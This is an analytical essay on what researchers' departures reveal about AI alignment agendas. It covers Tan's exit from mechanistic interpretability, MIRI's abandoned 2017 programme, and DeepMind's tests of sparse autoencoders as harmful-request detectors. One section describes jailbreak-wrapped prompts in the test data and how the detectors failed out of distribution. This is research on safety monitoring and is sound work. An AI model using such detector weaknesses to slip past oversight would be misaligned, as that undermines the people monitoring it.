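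This assumes that a strong enough doubt can overcome the difficulty of leaving. Some obstacles, such as a visa tied to one employer, stop people no matter how much they doubt. If such an obstacle keeps half of all would-be leavers in place, the exit rates in the first example fall from 30% and 15% to 15% and 7.5%. A departure then provides exactly as much evidence as before, while a stay raises the outsider's confidence only to 32%.

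### Escalation of commitment

Researchers might also stay because they chose the agenda. In what psychologists call escalation of commitment, people put more into a failing course of action when they are responsible for starting it. If the effect is strong, an outsider should learn very little from seeing an agenda's founders still working on it.

The idea goes back to Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students each played an executive at a company with money to develop either its consumer products or its industrial products. Some students chose which line to fund, while others learned that someone else had chosen. The students then saw how both lines performed over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two lines. Those who had chosen a line that later failed gave it the most money.

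Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the exercise in Polish and did not find the effect. Their 365 participants gave more money to whichever line was doing well, and whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference. The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's. Białek and colleagues left out a step from Staw's version in which the students who made the first decision had to justify it briefly in writing. They thought the step confounded the result, because explaining a choice also makes people remember it better. But if people escalate to defend a decision, having defended it in writing might contribute to the escalation, and researchers regularly defend their agendas in writing.

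Other attempts have also produced conflicting results. Białek and colleagues list a simulation of managers' decisions that produced escalation, a marketing study that did not, and a comparison in which German participants escalated but Chinese participants did not. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used standard methods from experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the original investment and when the news came with a financial loss. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. In FORRT's atlas of replications, the entry for Staw's paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one mixed result and one failure.

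So the founders of an agenda can bring themselves to leave it. Also, dividing imaginary money in one sitting, as participants did in the experiments, is not much like giving up a subject after five years. It seems reasonable to treat a founder's departure as slightly stronger evidence than a later member's, and a founder's staying as slightly weaker.

Companies that develop new products make a similar decision whenever they review a project. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish commission errors, where managers persist with a failing project, from omission errors, where they abandon a promising one too early. In two experiments with innovation managers, they found that these errors had different effects on how the managers handled their next failing project. A researcher's willingness to leave an agenda may likewise depend on what happened with the last one, which is unrelated to the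 merits of the current one.

Omission errors are also harder to discover. A drug company that keeps testing a compound that doesn't work will eventually learn this from the trials, but if it drops one that would have worked, it may never find out. A company with one compound has a further reason to keep going, because stopping the trial could mean closing the company, whereas a company with ten can move its staff to the other nine. A researcher whose reputation rests on a single agenda is in a similar position to the company with one compound.

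### Leaving an agenda one still believes in

People also leave agendas that they think are going well, for example because they need a better salary, their grant runs out, they have no supervisor, or their family has to move. Suppose that a fifth of researchers leave each year for such reasons and the rest behave as in the first example. The exit rates rise to 44% for a poor agenda and 32% for a promising one. The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4, and a departure lowers the outsider's confidence only to 24%, compared with 18% in the first example. If the researcher stays, the outsider's confidence still rises to 34%, because the unrelated departures remove the same share of people from both sorts of agenda.

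It is therefore worth asking why someone left. If they left because of a partner's new job, an outsider can ignore that departure, and each remaining one counts for more.

However, many practical reasons for leaving are partly connected to the agenda's quality. A grant may run out because the funder has lost faith, in which case the departure reflects the funder's opinion. Mentors may be scarce because experienced people have already left. But if companies offer higher pay to draw people from successful agendas into other work, promising agendas could lose more staff than poor ones. If yearly exit rates were 20% for promising agendas and 15% for poor ones, a departure would raise the outsider's confidence that the agenda is promising from 30% to 36%.

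Reputation is another motive for leaving. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* proposes that scientists enter a niche hoping it will add to their reputation, and leave if it doesn't. The idea is theoretical, but it fits Wentworth's view that researchers leave agendas that give them nothing to show.

Some evidence suggests that scientists who struggle to produce work switch topics more often, at least early in their careers. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive tenth of scientists changed topic less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more than average later on. One explanation it offers is that some early-career scientists keep switching because an area bores them or is too difficult to be productive in. Difficulty is better evidence about an area's prospects than boredom, which reveals little, but a topic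 that is too hard for a beginner may suit someone else.

### Daniel Tan's departure from mechanistic interpretability

Most people who leave an agenda never explain why, but Daniel Tan explained his reasons at length in December 2024. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, he announced that he was stepping away from mechanistic interpretability after spending six months trying to make progress on it. By "prosaic interpretability" he meant learning how language models think by observing them in experiments, without starting from a theory of neural networks. His reasons combine evidence about the field, evidence from his own projects, and motivation.

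His evidence about the field is mostly public. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for circuits, sets of model components that together carry out a task. Tan thought the most interesting circuit found in any language model was still the one for indirect object identification, which picks the right name to complete a sentence. He argued that if the methods worked well, researchers would already have mapped many interesting circuits in openly available models with 7 billion parameters. He added that researchers could not agree on what a feature is or how to extract one. He also thought they were studying single networks while developers were surrounding those networks with tools and other software.

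An outsider can check most of these claims without relying on Tan. The arguments may be good, but they would be just as good if he had stayed, so his departure adds only the evidence that someone who knew the subject found them persuasive.

If Tan knew something that outsiders didn't, it would have come from his own projects. He had once been convinced that SAEs would let researchers understand language models from end to end. He built a tool at a hackathon for visualising circuits made of SAE features, then worked on extending those circuits during a training programme run by Neel Nanda. The results showed some promise but were mediocre, and he came to suspect that existing SAEs were not good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits. He also searched Gemma-2b, a small Google model, for the circuits that make it refuse requests, and found almost nothing of interest.

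But Tan says that his findings "weren't very good" and hardly informed his views on specific questions. He came away with a general impression that the insides of models are messy in ways nobody can explain simply. That impression deserves some weight because it came from experience, but it is much weaker evidence than a failed experiment that others can inspect. The closest he comes to describing such an experiment is in a footnote, where he reports that SAEs trained on a base model (one without the later training that makes it an assistant) had turned up no interesting features for refusal. He says other researchers have since confirmed this independently.

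Tan also had personal reasons to leave. He considered himself reasonably competent but hadn't got very far, which he blamed on poor self-management, mediocre research taste and a lack of good mentors and collaborators. He thought the biggest problem was that he did not enjoy working on fundamental methods, which felt remote from the questions he cared about, such as what a model's goals and beliefs are. He preferred criticising existing interpretability work. He also admired the experiments of Owain Evans, another alignment researcher, and had a place to work with him from January.

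Tan's departure is therefore weak evidence about the agenda. Someone who dislikes the work, has made little progress in six months and has an attractive place waiting will probably leave however promising the agenda is. If the probability of leaving is 90% when the agenda is poor and 80% when it is promising, the ratio is about 1.1, and an outsider's confidence that the agenda is promising should fall from 30% to about 28%. These figures are guesses, but a ratio near 2 would be hard to justify given what Tan says about himself.

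He left while other people were becoming more hopeful. He mentions practical demonstrations in which interpretability methods beat the alternatives, start-ups such as Goodfire and Transluce, improved kinds of SAE, and long-standing critics who were withdrawing their doubts. All this made him feel conflicted about leaving. It also makes it unlikely that he was following a crowd, which is a reason to give his departure full weight. But many people with access to the same public evidence had drawn the opposite conclusion, and an outsider's initial estimate should take their optimism into account.

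His departure is not wholly independent of later ones. Nanda, in whose programme he had worked on SAE circuits, co-signed Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritize SAEs the following year. People who have used the same methods in the same programme are likely to run into some of the same problems, so an outsider shouldn't count their decisions as two independent pieces of evidence.

Tan's post hardly mentions short timelines as a reason for leaving, but they came up in the comments. One commenter thought that mechanistic interpretability would clearly be the best approach if powerful AI were a long way off, but that it probably could not develop fast enough. Tan agreed that short timelines were the crux. He had just talked to another researcher, Logan Riggs, who argued that more capable AI would speed up the research enough for it to be useful in time, but Tan was not convinced. So he may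 have believed both that the agenda could not work in time and that it did not suit him, and a reader of the original post would have noticed mainly the second reason. He wrote the post after making his decision, and how much he emphasizes each reason may not match how much it influenced him.

Tan still saw value in the agenda. He remained excited about training models to be interpretable and about automating interpretability, and he did not rule out coming back. He had also seriously considered joining two other mentors whose work on models' goals is close to interpretability. Some readers doubted that his new field differed from the old one in the way he described. One commenter objected that the experiments he admired were about what models do and had little to do with their internals. Tan conceded this but wanted to keep the word "interpretability" because the two kinds of work had similar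 aims.

Tan's remarks about the researchers he left behind may be more informative than his departure. In his experience, mechanistic interpretability researchers tend to drift towards increasingly obscure problems that make sense only within their own paradigms, and their skills interest mainly one another. He was not sure that the work had taught him much about training or evaluating language models, or about writing code for large experiments. He admits that on this last point he is generalising from a sample of one. But if other people's skills are equally hard to transfer, someone who has spent five years on the agenda would give up far more by leaving than Tan did after six months, so their staying is weaker evidence that they still believe in it.

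## MIRI's 2020 statement and the researchers who came after

Unlike Daniel Tan, who left a field whose papers anyone can read, MIRI's leaders gave up on a programme they had kept almost entirely private. Outsiders therefore know about its failure mostly from the leaders' own account. Those leaders had been confident about the programme in 2018 and were still fairly hopeful in 2019.

### What the programme was for

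In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017), MIRI told its supporters that it planned to spend the year on new directions in safety research. In a fundraising appeal later that year, MIRI (2017) added that it wanted to hire software engineers and would continue its older agenda, agent foundations, alongside the new work. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of reasoning systems that are part of the world they reason about. Such a system is smaller than its environment, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that work against one another.

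Nate Soares (2018) described MIRI's new research in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, writing for himself and several colleagues. Most AI developers rely on gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a network a little at a time to improve its outputs. Nobody designs the reasoning inside the finished network, and Soares expected systems built on such principles to be too opaque to align. MIRI wanted a replacement as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It also hoped to find parts of cognition that people could clearly understand, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet studied on a computer. Staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares did not expect the results to compete with ordinary machine learning any time soon, even at recognizing pictures of cats.

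Soares judged progress by what he called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He wrote that at ten he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and that the best mathematicians of 1700 were too. By twenty he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians developed. He thought people were still confused in this way about "optimization" and about what it would mean to aim an AI system at a goal. Deconfusion is hard to measure, and Soares acknowledged that the case for the new work was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

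Still, he wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research to end soon, and that some hoped it might eventually give them a way to approach every basic alignment problem. The researchers were a self-selected group. He warned applicants that if they weren't excited by logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, they probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. MIRI had relaxed its demand that recruits share its taste in research, but it still wanted a fairly close match. So MIRI had chosen the people who could later report on the programme partly because they already liked that kind of work.

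In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it had eight more research staff than two years earlier and a ninth about to start, against a goal of around ten. It also reported "steady progress" on the 2017 directions, though it was disappointed with the concrete results so far. A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed".

The number of staff would have given no warning of this. In the threshold model, an agenda in trouble loses people, but MIRI was recruiting with new money from donors, and its research team included people who worked on other things. The shortage of concrete results, which MIRI mentioned openly, was the better sign. That is easy to see in hindsight, but plenty of research that later succeeds has little to show after two or three years.

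### Keeping the research private

In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results stayed inside the organisation unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Soares argued that a theory of how to align optimization might also help somebody build more powerful AI, and that it is hard to tell beforehand which ideas will. He said that researchers who worried about this avoided certain thoughts, and that they reported thinking more freely when everyone in the room knew nothing would get out. Writing for outsiders also took time, and he doubted that half-formed ideas were much use to them. On balance he expected the policy to speed up the research significantly.

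He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere, and would have more trouble raising money, because donors could not see whether the work deserved their support. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that several donors disagreed with the policy or felt they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other organisations they could fund. MIRI could not tell how much this had reduced donations, because the price of cryptocurrency, which some supporters gave, had also fallen.

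Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from the failure, because no outside team could start where MIRI stopped. A second attempt is the usual way to tell whether an idea was bad or badly executed. Without one, outsiders have to decide how far to trust the people who reported the failure.

MIRI's incentives are a reason to trust its 2020 verdict more than its earlier optimism. In December 2019, when it reported steady progress, MIRI was trying to raise $1 million. In December 2020 it held no formal fundraiser. According to MIRI, it had already received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and about $2 million from others, and it wanted to firm up its plans before making its case to donors. Organisations gain little by announcing that their main project has failed. But MIRI's existing funding made the admission easier, and nothing shows that the earlier optimism was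 insincere.

### What Soares meant by failure

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported "less concrete progress than we expected" and said that MIRI was scaling the work back. Soares used the much harsher phrase "largely failed" in the longer update that month, by which he meant only that he and Yudkowsky had too little hope left in the project to keep it as their main effort.

This statement is about how two people would spend their time, and they could have made it while still thinking the idea might be right. Many of the staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory. They thought someone might rescue the projects by correcting mistakes in how MIRI had pursued them, though this would take time away from looking for a better plan. MIRI (2024) reported in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it had continued to support the 2017 programme on a smaller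 scale in 2021 and 2022, so its decision was closer to deprioritizing the programme than to closing it.

Soares could not say whether the theory itself was at fault. Someone who has just watched a project fail might seem well placed to know. But a project this ambitious would probably have failed within three years even if the theory was sound. Suppose an outsider in 2017 gave the theory a 30% chance of being sound, and gave a sound theory a 20% chance of producing a clear success by 2020. A flawed theory would certainly fail. After the failure, the chance that the theory is sound is

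(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

The outsider should lose only four points of confidence in the theory. If a sound theory had a 70% chance of succeeding in that time, the same failure would lower the outsider's confidence to 11%. MIRI's leaders presumably learned more than the fact that they had not succeeded, but they didn't publish what else they learned.

The deadline explains why they stopped while they still had some hope. Soares thought alignment researchers had to finish before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work people do. If a project was moving slowly enough, he thought it was better to drop it for something with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems.

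MIRI's researchers disagreed about when AGI would arrive. In a poll of most of them in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years away and the mean was 14.6 years. One researcher said 52 years, and would have had far less reason than the rest to drop a slow project, even with the same opinion of its theory. The poll came three years after the decision, and estimates in 2020 were probably somewhat longer, since the model behind ChatGPT and its successor, GPT-4, had impressed some of the staff more than they expected.

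The pandemic may have led the leaders to doubt the 2017 directions and abandon them sooner than they would have in a normal year in Berkeley. Many researchers spent 2020 living and working together in rural areas. MIRI said this arrangement shortened feedback cycles and led to more experiments on the most important questions, and therefore to more changes of direction, the biggest of which was abandoning the 2017 directions.

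MIRI's leaders left the programme without having found something better. They remained pessimistic about most of other alignment researchers' proposals and did not expect their next project to resemble anything popular outside MIRI. Under the threshold model, this departure would be strong evidence against the programme, because researchers with poor alternatives leave only when their estimate of it is very low. But people who think nearly every alignment proposal will fail are likely to abandon nearly any proposal they try. Their departure should therefore worry funders deciding whether to pay for alignment research at all more than funders choosing between this agenda and another.

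The other departures are harder to interpret. MIRI said some staff were leaving because it was moving away from the work they were particularly suited for. They may or may not have lost faith in that work. The colleagues who stayed to try to rescue it were presumably more hopeful than he was, but MIRI did not publish their reasons either.

### What MIRI kept working on

MIRI had continued its agent foundations research alongside the newer line of work from the start, but some readers mistakenly took the 2020 statement to mean that it had abandoned agent foundations. The two are easy to confuse, because both aimed at deconfusion and Soares had described the newer one as a fresh angle on the same sort of problem. The public work that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 was in agent foundations. It included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of thinking about agents that does not assume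 a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which models reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, though MIRI made no effort to expand it.

The failure of the 2017 programme should still lower an outsider's opinion of agent foundations a little, because Soares had called the new research "quite contiguous" with the old. He did not know whether the programme failed because of a flaw in the shared approach, which agent foundations may also have, or because of the way MIRI ran the project, which would hardly affect agent foundations.

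### The team Soares mentored

In September 2022 three early-career researchers, Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa, began a new project at MIRI, and Soares occasionally mentored them. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. They started with what Soares calls the sharp left turn, the worry that an AI system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Later they looked for basic insights into how an idealised goal-directed agent would think. The project shared the 2017 programme's aim of deconfusion and some of its secrecy, but was not a continuation of it.

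Four of the six discussed how it went in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a dialogue in which two users, Bird Concept and Raemon, asked the questions.

| Researcher | The project's results | Concrete problems | Soares's mentorship | Plans afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | Underwhelming | Too few | Communication was difficult and meetings were too far apart | Look for work in interpretability or AI control |
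| Barnett | Disappointing, apparently a failure | The team often lost months on work Soares didn't find promising | Uncomfortable, but he learned things that would be hard to learn elsewhere | Undecided, and considering communications and politics |
| Gillen | A failure at solving any part of alignment | The team found quite a few | Extremely valuable in the last few months | Continue with similar problems |
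| Hebbar | No overall verdict, but he was still somewhat excited about his current direction | His problem was concrete enough to work on | Led to his current direction | Continue |

(AI control is the attempt to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm.)

Gillen gave the most enthusiastic account and Kwa the most critical, but they agreed about the results. Gillen, who was pushing back against the tone of Kwa's account, wrote that he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life, but he still called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. Kwa acknowledged that he had learned to think more concretely about cognition, which was the main skill Soares had been trying to teach.

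They differed over what counted as progress. Asked for an example of successful deconfusion, Gillen described trying to build the simplest model of an agent that could learn more about the world without its goal changing meaning. He began with an agent whose picture of the world was a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and how each depends on the others. The agent could replace one part of the diagram with a more detailed version without changing the part that defined its goal. Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing that required the agent to model its own future planning, which led the team to problems that MIRI's older research on logical induction and self-reference had tried to solve.

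Gillen considered this a fairly typical success. It taught him why the older work mattered and gave him practice in turning a vague worry into a model he could test on paper. But he said it produced no insight that was new to other people. It could reasonably be considered good training for a theorist, but it did little to advance the field.

Kwa complained that the team had too few concrete problems. He thought people learn a skill best on problems they can solve at least half the time, and the team was solving far fewer. He also took the shortage as a sign that the project was moving too slowly to be as good as he had hoped, and he enjoyed the work less because of it. Gillen found the complaint odd, because making vague problems concrete was a large part of what they were there to learn.

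The method may suit some people better than others. Kwa described it as starting with two conflicting intuitions, such as that something is possible and that it is impossible, then working through cases and trying to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. In one exercise about free will, Asher drives past a cliff and feels able to swerve off it, but in a deterministic universe Asher could not have swerved. Kwa saw only an ambiguity in the word "could", and never understood how Soares found pairs of intuitions worth pursuing. He thought Hebbar or Gillen might be better at this step. Hebbar thought he was naturally more comfortable with open-ended problems, and added that someone can have a good enough sense of such a problem to work on it but be unable to convey that sense to others.

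If he is right, the chance of success depends on who is doing the research, as researchers who stay with an agenda sometimes say in their own defence. Kwa's failure to make progress on these problems would then be weak evidence about Hebbar's chances. But this defence is hard for an outsider to assess, because the same description would fit a researcher who only imagines that he has a good sense of the problem.

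The four also experienced Soares's mentorship at different times. He spent about one week in six with the team, for about four hours a day. Barnett thought things improved markedly around June 2023, when they finally understood what Soares wanted, but that this was too late. Gillen had joined only in May. Kwa had worked full time until March and part time afterward. So Gillen's experience came mostly from the better period and Kwa's mostly from the worse one, and both descriptions could be accurate.

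Kwa found it hard to disagree with Soares, who became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood. Kwa believed the team had learned from this to voice fewer objections. Barnett also described their conversations as uncomfortable. Gillen estimated that communication problems had made the project take about twice as long, but he thought Soares had done a good job given his goals. None of them wished Soares had stayed away. Kwa was certain it would have been a mistake to start without him, because learning how Soares thought had been the whole point of the bet.

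### Soares's reply

Kwa and the others wrote the dialogue without Soares and then asked him to respond. He warned that he had only skimmed it, but he thought it lacked the history of the arrangement. As he recalled, Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group, and he had been happy to fund them but reluctant to give them much of his attention. They settled on occasional meetings, which neither side thought ideal. He also objected that his hopes were not the ones "nominally driving this operation".

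The team agreed with part of this. Kwa mentioned that Soares had told them in advance that his time would be limited. If Soares's account is right, the project's failure is weak evidence about deconfusion, because the junior researchers saw their mentor only one week in six and he withheld most of his detailed ideas, worried that they might help build more capable AI. Kwa blamed a mixture of the team's inexperience, Soares's methods and the difficulty of communicating with him.

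Soares and Kwa also agreed about the events of one episode but described it differently. Frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, Kwa had asked what else he might usefully work on, and they came up with two ideas: a program with transparent workings that could tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and a study of how neural networks transfer style. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months, made little progress, and then learned that Soares had never been very excited about them. Soares remembered saying that he could not see how such projects would help, but that Kwa should go ahead if he thought he had something to learn. The episode sounds like poor guidance in Kwa's account and like an experiment Kwa chose for himself in Soares's.

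### Who carried on

The researchers' verdicts matched their plans. Gillen and Hebbar, who were continuing, were the most positive. Barnett, who was undecided, placed himself somewhere between Kwa and Gillen. Kwa, who was moving to other work, was the most critical. If plans and verdicts were unrelated, this order would still occur by chance one time in 12, so the match is suggestive at best.

The dialogue also doesn't show whether the researchers' verdicts led to their plans. Kwa's verdict seems to have done so, because he said he noticed the shortage of concrete problems in about March, half a year before the dialogue, and went part time because of it. Hebbar's remark about open-ended problems suggests a preference that could have shaped both his opinion and his plans. Any of the four researchers might also have adjusted his memories to fit a decision he had already made. The dialogue can't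 rule this out, because nobody recorded their opinions during the project.

The labels leave out some uncertainty. Gillen was continuing, but he worried about getting stuck on intractable problems forever, and he planned to use the next few months partly to test whether he was good enough at this kind of work to keep doing it. Barnett was thinking of leaving, although he thought research like this might be almost the only technical work that helps if Soares's picture of alignment was correct. Even then, he wondered whether the technical problem was simply too hard.

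Outsiders can assess Kwa's broader argument for leaving because it doesn't depend on inside knowledge. He thought agent foundations was progressing too slowly, and that researchers studying neural networks should collect more data before trying to theorise. He gave the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out from first principles in the 1940s and 1950s that living things must pass on hereditary information digitally. Von Neumann got no further, and it took X-ray data to reveal the structure of DNA. Kwa also suggested that relativity would have been easy to discover with enough observations, but he later added a note saying that a reader's comment had changed his mind about this. He also added a note recommending the same reader's account of the DNA case.

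Late in the project, the team consulted the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, who pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier had he heard them sooner. The main one was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain. As Kwa understood the rules, the team needed Soares's approval to share Soares's ideas. Since they were there to absorb his way of thinking, it was hard to say which ideas were their own, and they shared very little. Secrecy can therefore keep researchers on a team because they haven't heard the objections that would have persuaded them to leave.

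### MIRI after 2023

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy work and public communication would probably take priority over research, because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and because the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings about extinction than it expected. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Soares and Yudkowsky had gone further, believing that people should not attempt technical alignment with their present mental abilities and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence.

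These judgments cover the whole field, so an outsider can learn little from them about the 2017 programme. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with them in a footnote. She thought that in the medium to long term MIRI's comparative advantage was in research, and that it should hire more people for empirical work.

A commenter on the update doubted that the failures so far justified such pessimism. The commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to form an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared background assumptions. If those assumptions were wrong, everyone who held them would have failed for the same reason, and their failures would be weak evidence about what someone with different assumptions could do. MIRI's experience fits this worry well, since Soares took part in both the 2017 programme and the 2022 project.

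MIRI stopped employing its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024. It explained in a newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this sort of work producing significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group with MIRI handling its money, but decided to part ways. A staff member added in the comments that the leadership didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed.

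Garrabrant and his colleagues lost their jobs at MIRI but planned to continue the research independently. This report counts them as stayers, while the people who had given up on the agenda were still at MIRI. Counting resignations and redundancies would misclassify both groups.

Abram Demski, one of the team, had been out of work for a little over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). Several people, including some at MIRI, had told him he should keep doing roughly what he had been doing. He intended to go on studying when an AI system that can modify itself, or build a successor, will preserve its safety properties, which he treats as part of a wider question about when one intelligence can trust another. He was asking readers for money in the post, so he had a reason to describe the work favourably, but he was also prepared to continue it without a salary.

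MIRI has not disowned the team's research. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee giving a personal opinion called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas now basic to discussions of agency. At the end of 2024, MIRI was still supporting some alignment research, although its new focus was informing policymakers and the public (MIRI, 2024).

Demski's sharpest criticism was of secrecy. His time at MIRI left him feeling burned out on highly secretive work. Everyone had assumed that something would happen if they came up with a good enough result, but he never knew what. He also thought that secret research was significantly slower because it lacked the feedback that public research gets. Soares had predicted the opposite in 2018. Kwa likewise thought his team had been too cautious about sharing, though Gillen found the rules basically reasonable.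 If Demski and Kwa are right, secrecy may have been one of the implementation failures that Soares could not rule out in 2020. But their evidence is indirect, because Kwa arrived after MIRI had scaled back the 2017 programme and Demski does not say which projects he had in mind.

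## The 2025 deprioritization of sparse autoencoders

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to do less work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), it published the experiments that had given disappointing results, which MIRI never did for its 2017 programme. Outsiders can therefore examine the SAE evidence directly and consider separately how much the team's judgment adds to that evidence.

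### How an SAE works

If each number in a model's list of activations stood for one concept, researchers could simply read the list, but a single number tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model can represent more concepts than it has numbers because each concept is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list. The list x for a given piece of text is then a sum of a few such patterns:

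x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here f₁ to fₘ are the directions, and each a is how strongly its concept is present. There are many more concepts, m, than entries in the list, but for any one text nearly all the a's are zero.

Researchers train an SAE to recover both the directions and the strengths from many examples of x. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. An encoder multiplies x by a table of learned weights and sets most of the results to zero. The results, z₁ to zₘ, are called latents, and only a few are active at once. A decoder has one learned direction d for each latent and adds them up to make a reconstruction of x:

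x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

where b is a constant list of numbers. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The distance is large when the reconstruction is inaccurate, and the sparsity penalty is large when many latents are active. A larger λ produces fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways but have the same trade-off.

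Researchers train an SAE without specifying which concepts it should find, then work out what each latent stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. Early SAEs, trained on small models, had latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and developers later scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

The hope of finding deception inside a model depends on the learned directions d matching the model's own directions f. If they matched, researchers could search something close to a list of the model's concepts without knowing beforehand how it represents deception. But the training objective rewards only accuracy and sparsity, so training doesn't establish whether latents that do well on both are also the model's concepts.

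### The test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with a goal as ambitious as detecting deception, they should already make some easier task possible, or at least compete with existing methods on it. They chose to detect harmful requests from users. The detector had to generalise out of distribution, that is, keep working on requests unlike the ones it was trained on.

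The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. It also added innocent requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in it. The out-of-distribution set used different collections, two jailbreaks absent from the training data, and new innocent tasks such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in the out-of-distribution set.

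The SAE detectors were classifiers that could use only a few latents. The team compared them with an ordinary linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's activations. They expected the probe to do better on familiar data, because it had more information, but the SAE detectors to do better on unfamiliar data. A probe with thousands of weights can pick up accidental patterns in its training set, and a classifier restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less prone to this.

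Smith and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution, where it misranked roughly one pair in a thousand.

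Detectors with a single latent could not fit the training set. Detectors with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse out of distribution, the reverse of what the team had predicted.

The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because it had trained them on ordinary text rather than the model's own conversations. It retrained some from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others. Both methods helped, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

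The team also tested whether the SAE discarded useful information by training one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstruction of them. The table shows how much performance dropped when the probe used the reconstruction.

| | Training set | New examples of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chat | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

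The loss is negligible on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, it would lower a probe's score from about 0.999 to about 0.95 or 0.96, which means the probe would rank about one pair in 20 or 25 wrongly. So the reconstructions were missing information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests, and a developer who tested only on familiar data would have thought the SAE nearly lossless.

SAEs did help in one respect, by exposing a flaw in the data. Early on, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and one of the best appeared to be a latent for question marks. The harmful requests were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a detector could have done well by spotting punctuation. The team corrected this and other formatting differences, but they weren't sure they would have noticed the problem using linear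 probes alone.

The linear probe was trained on data that the SAE had helped to clean, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Part of the probe's near-perfect score may be due to the SAE. But the cleaning also helped the SAE detectors, and they still performed worse than the probe.

### Whether the test was fair

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the result. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have done badly. The concept may be simple, but the SAE may have learned it badly or missed some of its components. Or the SAE may have represented the accidental patterns just as well as the real ones, so that restricting a detector to a few latents didn't make it more likely to rely on the real ones. The team guessed that several of these were true at once. Better training could fix a badly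 learned or missing concept, but could do little if the concept isn't simple.

A commenter on the post thought the test was unfair in principle. It searched the model for a human concept, but SAEs are attractive because they might find the concepts the model actually uses. Suppose the model has a concept of "schmarmful" intent that overlaps almost perfectly with what the data labellers meant by harmful. An SAE that found the model's concept exactly would have succeeded, yet it would still score lower than a probe trained on the human labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

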